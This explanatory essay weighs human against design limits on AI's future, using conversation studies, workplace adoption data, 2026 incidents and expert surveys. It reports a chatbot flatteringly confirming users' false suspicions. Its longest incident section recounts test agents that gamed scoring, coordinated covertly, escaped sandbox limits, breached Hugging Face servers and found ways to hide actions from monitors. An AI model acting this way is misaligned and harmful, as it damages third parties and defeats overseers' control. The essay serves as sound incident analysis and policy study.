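| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

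The last column includes some conversations with only moderate potential. It probably undercounts, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depends heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of use.

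The false beliefs usually began with the user, who brought a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some users came to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Others asked Claude to judge their partner, or sent messages Claude had drafted without changing a word and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users who adopted a false belief expressed no regret.

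### How far to trust the rates

Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and the team used Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's own product. When they compared the models' ratings with human ones, over 95 percent were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

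Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 50 false cases per 100,000 conversations. The researchers report 76 severe cases per 100,000 for beliefs, and they warn that their figures are not precise estimates.

Rates per conversation don't show how many people are affected. Someone who has 1,000 conversations in a year, each with an independent 0.076 percent risk, has about a 53 percent chance of at least one severe case. The real chance is probably much lower for most people and higher for a few, because the risk rises with a user's distress, isolation or emotional attachment to the chatbot. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how cases were spread across users.

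The trend over time comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise.

Anthropic released new models shortly before the sharp rise, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 disempowering ones and 500 complaints about simple errors. If better models halve the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 2 percent to 2.7 percent even though there are still only 20 disempowering conversations.

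Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave below-average ratings only when the signs of harm concerned their values or actions, and those signs often included regret.

A company that trained its AI on such ratings alone could therefore make the problem worse. Developers often guide training with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will favour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so on these prompts the preference model neither worsened the problem nor reduced it.

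Under the repair test, this is a design limit, because a preference model that penalised such replies could reduce them without changing the users. But the ratings are consistent with the flattery experiments, in which people preferred the model that served them worse. A company that fixes the problem may lose some of its users to a rival.

### From conversations to society

Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write "Gradual Disempowerment", and *Who's in Charge?* proposes a link between the two papers. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with those who don't. If the people using AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects their values less well, more of the economy and culture will move away from what people want.

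This could happen, but the conversations are weak evidence for it. The rates are highest in personal relationships, where market competition doesn't push people to let AI write for them, and lowest in technical work such as software, where competition is much stronger.

To change society's direction, the harms would also have to push the same way. A chatbot that talks one person into leaving a good marriage and another into staying in a bad one harms both without changing society's direction. The records also include no comparison with life without AI. People would still hear friends call their former partners toxic and read in horoscopes what they should do.

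A more basic difficulty, which Sharma and colleagues accept, is that one kind of disempowerment can occur without the other. A clerk who loses her job to AI may understand her situation perfectly, know what she values and act on it, and still have no influence over the economy. A very low rate of situational disempowerment would therefore give little reason to worry less about the gradual kind.

### Feedback between AI and culture

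AI could push millions of people in one direction if it learned their opinions, repeated them back to people and then learned from the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lock a whole population into a false belief.

In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. Each user collects evidence privately and also listens to the AI, which bases its estimate on the users' beliefs. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

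Whether the error grows depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let n be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group settles on a false answer if

n × a × b > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is 0.81, and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, so old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence arrives and the early errors become permanent.

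A large n doesn't guarantee this result, because an AI that learns from millions of people gives each of them very little weight. The model leaves out users who talk to one another or check facts, and AI systems that learn from something other than human opinion.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy played a person with a view on a question such as whether population decline is good, and all consulted an "authority" that only summarised their opinions. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and copies of one model may agree more easily than people do.

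Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and a website that offered OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers used AI to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured the diversity of users' messages by how far apart on the tree concepts picked at random from those messages tended to be. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

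They checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards on the days when the website switched to a newer version of GPT. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. They found a downward bend at all three switches they could test.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active 1 percent of users, updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of the analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two.

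Even if the switches did reduce diversity, that doesn't establish a loop. A new version might refuse more political questions or write better code, and either change would alter what people typed from the first day. To show a loop, the researchers would need evidence that the new version had learned from opinions an earlier one had shaped. The measure is also based on what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops happened and call for randomised trials.

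If the loop is real, better design could weaken it. According to Qiu and colleagues, current training methods treat human feedback as though AI had no influence on it. Developers could correct for that influence without users having to become more independent-minded. Restoring opinions that had already disappeared would be harder, because nobody would be left to express them in the training data.

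### Whether organisations hold AI back

A company may have to reorganise before AI changes what it produces, whereas a chatbot can affect a person within one conversation. Early adoption by firms was slow. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share using it rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so its newer, higher figures aren't directly comparable with these.

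Programmers adopted AI much faster, and their work leaves detailed records. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised programmers' output by only 3.6 percent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. It put no limit on spending for AI tools.

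The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusted for company-wide trends, and attributed an increase of about 46 percent to AI. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first adopted AI, and it grew with use.

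The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and his colleagues think these methods miss part of a gain that grows over time. They also regard this company as an unusually favourable case.

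Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. All this code had to be checked, but the number of reviewers had grown by half while the number of pull requests had more than tripled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
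| Given written comments by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company dealt with the shortage of human attention mainly by spending less of it on each change. This is a small example of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to remove people from decisions, although here it came from a management target. The company has seen no clear sign of damage so far. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss security flaws and code that nobody understands any more.

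### Why more code produced few extra releases

Writing code is only an early step in producing software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

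With all the tools combined, developers saved 180 percent more sets of changes, worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. New apps also became more common in most of the app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Faster programming also doesn't give people more hours in which to use apps.

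Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. In the earlier worked example, with human input fixed at 1, that elasticity would keep output below 1.26 however much AI input increased.

This is evidence that human effort was the limiting factor in producing software with the AI tools available up to early 2026. It doesn't measure the elasticity that matters most for the long run, between human judgement and AI in producing a good future. The low ceiling also depends on later stages continuing to need people, and in Demirer and colleagues' model it disappears if AI can do every stage without human review. The company that He and colleagues studied had already stopped requiring a person to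 review some of its code.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that they expect it to spread slowly, as earlier inventions did. They still think its effects could be as large as those of the industrial revolution. Narayanan restated their case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote he gave that July at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

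He divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve AI's capabilities, companies build products that use them, early users experiment with the products, and organisations then restructure around what the technology makes possible. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

His main example is the electric factory. At first, factory owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, and they gained little. Electricity could carry power to any part of the building, so the larger gains came from rearranging the whole factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

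The software records fit this account fairly well. At the company He and colleagues studied, adoption raised output by about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. However, the company took only months to change how it reviewed code. AI may also be able to help plan the reorganisation it requires, whereas electricity couldn't help design a better factory layout. New companies can avoid much of the delay by organising around AI from the start.

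Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. One possible cause he gives is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

That condition makes the framework less useful for predicting the long run. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, worry about systems far more capable than people, which might not need a hospital or an insurance company to reorganise before they could act. The history of electricity is a good guide to how quickly ordinary businesses will change, but it offers little evidence about such systems.

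### Why a slow start need not limit the outcome

Organisations that adapt slowly may only delay the outcome. Suppose one country takes 10 years to reorganise around AI and another takes 50, and both then have the same good future for a million years. The slower country loses 40 years, or 0.004 percent of the total. The delay could matter enormously to the people living through it, but it would barely change the value of the long-run future.

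The speed of AI adoption matters more if it changes a country's long-run outcome. Slow adoption by businesses could give voters and legislators time to notice problems while most people still have jobs and bargaining power. In that case, faster adoption might make the long-run future worse, just as cutting the wrong tariff can leave a country poorer.

Slowness could also be harmful, because institutions don't all adapt at the same pace. An army can buy autonomous weapons without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganise, and a legislature that adapts more slowly may regulate those weapons too late.

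How organisations adapt may therefore matter more than how long they take. The labour laws that came with the electric factory affected how owners and workers shared the gains, and a country that took twice as long to pass better laws might still have ended up better off.

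## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show

Events in the second half of 2026 give some evidence about whether the people in charge of AI would accept limits on themselves after something went wrong, which records of ordinary use can't show. In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some of their training.

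### The July attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent (an AI system that can work unaided for long periods) has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

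The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating how. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

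The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out the hidden answers without breaking into the programs, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

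### Faults in the systems

Training had probably encouraged the cheating. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a program found a way to copy the original, questioned whether this was allowed, and received a high reward. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses such rewards, makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

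The agents also influenced one another. One stopped because its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a message board. Others read the same board, called the attack unethical and left.

Good behaviour by most agents may not be enough when there are so many of them. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a forbidden message board. The chance that at least one does so is about 86 percent, and the other agents can then find the board.

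OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack. When it later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not extended them to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved some of its monitoring using what it learned from the attack.

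Even allowing for that, the repair test points fairly clearly to design as the limit, because different software would probably have prevented the attack without any change in the people running the tests.

### Faults in supervision

OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs well before the attack, as its technical report shows.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
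| June 27 | Suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | An outage, and signs that an intruder controlled an internal system | Staff took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | Staff began stopping tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

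The systems misbehaved first, but OpenAI then had more than seven weeks to understand what was happening. By the time it did, agents had also broken into its own network and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The decision on June 27 is the hardest to excuse, because responders knew that agents were using the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so if that rule had existed and the alert had been rated that severe, staff would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

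This too was a design limit by the repair test, since a clearer rule would have helped the same employees make a better decision. But neither the company nor the investigators have publicly explained why staff let the test continue. If the staff didn't understand the danger, they resemble the engineer who misjudged the wind. If they understood it but thought a delay would cost too much, they might have found a reason to ignore a clearer rule as well. Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle this because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

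### Who gets to investigate

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI made the connection on July 20, told Hugging Face, and went public on July 21. By this account, OpenAI was slow to discover its models' role but disclosed it promptly once it knew.

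OpenAI's openness afterwards was also limited. It could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, though the investigators state that, apart from the removals they noted, none affected their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had worried the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

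A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents. METR, the research nonprofit where Wijk and Cotra work, has also asked for deeper inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

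Aviation shows that such a rule is possible. Airlines don't decide what crash investigators may publish, and their executives are presumably no more candid by nature than those of AI companies. The lack of an investigation is therefore another limit of design, at least until companies show that they can block a law requiring one.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training runs longer, while smaller ones continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. It also delayed the release of its Astra model and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as the company's main security document.

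Despite the first round of repairs, another research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1.

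According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said its tests had found no way for agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

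These pauses are evidence for the design view. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to continue, and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the September pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI adopted new rules without first hiring better people. However, it paused only after its systems had escaped, and the executives who decided when it was safe to resume stood to benefit from resuming.

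### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is a better test in one respect, because the company says no incident caused it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

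During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic still released new versions of its products on November 9, ten days before it listed its shares. But the blogger believes Anthropic postponed something, because its listing documents disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law, though written for a different purpose, therefore made a voluntary safety claim somewhat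 more credible.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down also worried some startup customers. But Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slower development suits the companies financially, because each generation of models costs more to build. If he is right, the delay is weaker evidence about whether companies will sacrifice profit for safety.

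Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The company evidently considers a longer wait worthwhile if its rivals have to wait too, as one would expect under competitive pressure. This implies that a binding rule could bring about a longer wait than one company's good intentions could.

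### Rivals and staff

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the AI industry in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that the industry lacked enforcement as well as a formal agreement to slow down. Race officials penalise drivers who ignore the flag, so no driver loses a place by being careful.

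Some of the pressure for restraint came from employees. In July, nearly 400 people at OpenAI signed a petition for an industry-wide slowdown in advanced development, according to three safety researchers whom the company later fired. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes a letter with a more cautious request, for the industry to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

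In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators a permanent place within it, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman and Elon Musk supported a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators more access, but he told reporters that more spending on safety would let the company "continue to progress model capability a lot". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed slowing down.

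The AI companies say they want to slow down together, but competition law may prevent it, because a joint slowdown could be treated as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. This is about as clear a design limit as the repair test can produce, since an exemption for safety agreements would remove the obstacle without changing anyone's motives. However, companies might also use the exemption to hide price-fixing.

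The dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers is harder to classify. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They believe the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI maintains that they mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence doesn't show who is right. If the researchers are right, stronger whistleblower protections might have saved their jobs, but would not have made their managers want to hear their concerns.

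Employees have this influence partly because AI companies still need them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on how new recruits can spread safety practices. He describes asking them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers can refuse to do work their leaders need, as the soldiers in Moscow did when they refused orders. Researchers would lose much of that power if AI did the research.

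### Voluntary promises and binding law

Governments mostly relied on companies' promises. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. Such a code can help companies that already want to be careful, but a company can stop following it if it becomes too burdensome. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* judged American regulators unlikely to intervene. State officials have been more active. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the July attack.

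The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But these duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the market, so the law can miss dangers that first appear in models used only inside the company. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

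Amodei's proposals for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would close this gap. Developers would have to assess each leading model when they began training it or using it internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. Amodei wants to make compliance compulsory because one careless company could endanger everyone. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

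On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improved. Their essay doesn't specify what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. Both views can be partly right, since a rule can make AI safer and still favour the company that proposed it.

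A different criticism is that national law can't delay development long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Parrack argues that America could slow down without losing its lead, but a lead of a year or two could cover six weeks of delay many times over and still be far too short for the slowdown Lifland thinks is needed.

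Under the repair test, a treaty would make the limit a matter of design only if the states concerned would adopt and enforce it. The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence of whether they would, because each company could resume whenever it chose and none had to trust a foreign rival's inspectors.

### How much three pauses can prove

OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay show that companies under commercial pressure sometimes restrain themselves, but don't establish how often. Even if all three were independent and chosen at random, the chance of a company pausing could be as low as 37 percent, because three pauses in a row would still happen about one time in 20 at that rate (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

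The three cases are also far from a random sample. Two come from the same company, and all three are well known because the company involved paused. If we also count OpenAI's decisions to continue the test on June 27 and to restart testing on July 7, companies chose to pause in three out of five decisions. There may be other cases in which a company noticed a problem, carried on and told nobody. Since July, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the incidents that first made the news were a small part of what had happened.

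Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that described their own conduct shortly before or after asking investors for money. Their accounts include embarrassing details, which makes them more believable, but outsiders have checked only parts of them.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable to restraint. The harm was serious enough to frighten people but small enough to repair, and OpenAI could still shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. If later failures are harder to detect or reverse, stopping after the damage is done will help much less.

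None of the pauses lasted long enough to test whether a company would let a rival overtake it. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Keeping that promise while a competitor trained a more powerful model would be much stronger evidence of restraint than anything either company did in 2026.

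## What surveys of experts show

The main surveys of AI experts cover how likely a disaster is, which scenarios are worrying and how fast AI will improve. None covers whether human limits or design limits would hold the long-run future back more, so the answers are only indirect evidence on that question.

### How likely researchers think a disaster is

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, is the fourth in a series of surveys that Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts research project, has run since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited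 by mistake.

In the most quoted question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024, the mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

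The doubling of the median probably doesn't reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording, and in 2024 the figure across all wordings was 51 percent. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5 to 10 even if very few people have changed their answer. The mean rose by only about two points.

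Either average also hides how much researchers disagree. The middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

The question doesn't specify how the disaster would happen. One researcher might answer 10 percent because a misaligned AI could seize power, and another might give the same answer because companies could replace people until nobody has any influence. The first risk reflects a design limit, and the second perhaps a human one.

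Respondents also estimate the overall long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by dividing 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results from 2,778 researchers. Of these, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

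This scale doesn't measure the loss that Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about. Common-sense utopia would surely count as "extremely good", but they think it may be worth only a small share of what humanity could achieve. The 10 percent figure for a surviving future could therefore still be right even if every researcher in the survey were an optimist.

### Sorting the scenarios

Researchers in the survey also rated how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The table gives the share who said "substantial" or "extreme" concern in 2024, as Portfolio reports it. It also classifies each scenario by the repair test, which is whether a different AI system or formal rule would fix the outcome with people unchanged.

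| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Limit under the repair test |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% | Design, if a rule can cover every AI system |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% | Design, if a rule can cover every AI system |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% | Design |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 69–72% | Human |
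| AI increases economic inequality | 69–72% | Design where voters control taxes, human where they don't |
| A powerful AI has the wrong goals | 46% | Design |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% | Design |

At first sight, these ratings favour the human view. In most of the top five scenarios, people misuse AI or share its benefits badly. Far more researchers worry about each of the five than about either of the two scenarios in which the AI itself goes wrong.

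The repair test gives different results because it sorts problems by what would fix them instead of who is to blame. A terrorist who wants a virus will keep wanting one, but an AI that refuses to help and laboratories that check who is ordering DNA could together stop him. The result for false information is less clear. A cap on length and speed removed AI's advantage in the persuasion experiments, but such a cap does little if anyone can run a system that ignores it. Only the authoritarian ruler is a clear human limit, since he chooses the design and would reject a better one.

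The same ratings support the human view if we sort by blame and mostly support the design view if we sort by remedy. Sorting by remedy tends to undercount human limits, but we can't determine from the ratings which way of sorting is right.

Concern is also a poor measure of how much a problem would reduce the value of the long-run future. A 10 percent chance of extinction reduces expected value as much as certainty that the future will be 10 percent worse forever. Deepfakes could do that much damage if they permanently ruined people's ability to govern themselves, but a researcher may call them a substantial concern just because they are likely and already happening.

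The 2023 list had eleven scenarios, including one in which automation leaves most people economically powerless and another in which it leaves them struggling to find meaning. AI Impacts reported that at least a third of researchers thought each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many researchers therefore think concern is warranted about the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear and the problem of meaning that Bostrom examines in *Deep Utopia*.

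### What changes when the question changes

AI researchers seldom mention extinction when asked an open question about their concerns. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included such a question, with the answers sorted by hand. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, and most wrote about more immediate social problems. The survey's response rate was only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. Its findings are consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still spend more time worrying about surveillance.

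In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* took a similar gap in the 2023 survey to mean that society would be slow to adopt what was technically possible. That would fit the idea that organisations hold AI back, but both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will use them for. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap, and it is a reason not to rely on any single number from these surveys.

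*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is the only study here that asks for a primary cause of an AI catastrophe, and its respondents were 241 language models. They chose between loss of control over AI, competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use. Loss of control received 88 percent of the answers, competitive pressure 10 percent, organisational failure 1 percent and malicious use almost none.

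These answers are weak evidence about what would cause a catastrophe, because the models learned from human writing, in which the most familiar story is of a machine escaping control. The question is worth asking human experts, though the options overlap. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents escaped control and the staff let the test continue, so a respondent could reasonably attribute the attack to either loss of control or organisational failure.

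### Asking engineers about politics

People who train AI models know a good deal about whether developers can correct a model's faults, but they have no special knowledge of whether elections would restrain a government that no longer needed workers, or whether rich people would become more generous. Most of the human view depends on questions like these last two, which political scientists, historians and psychologists study.

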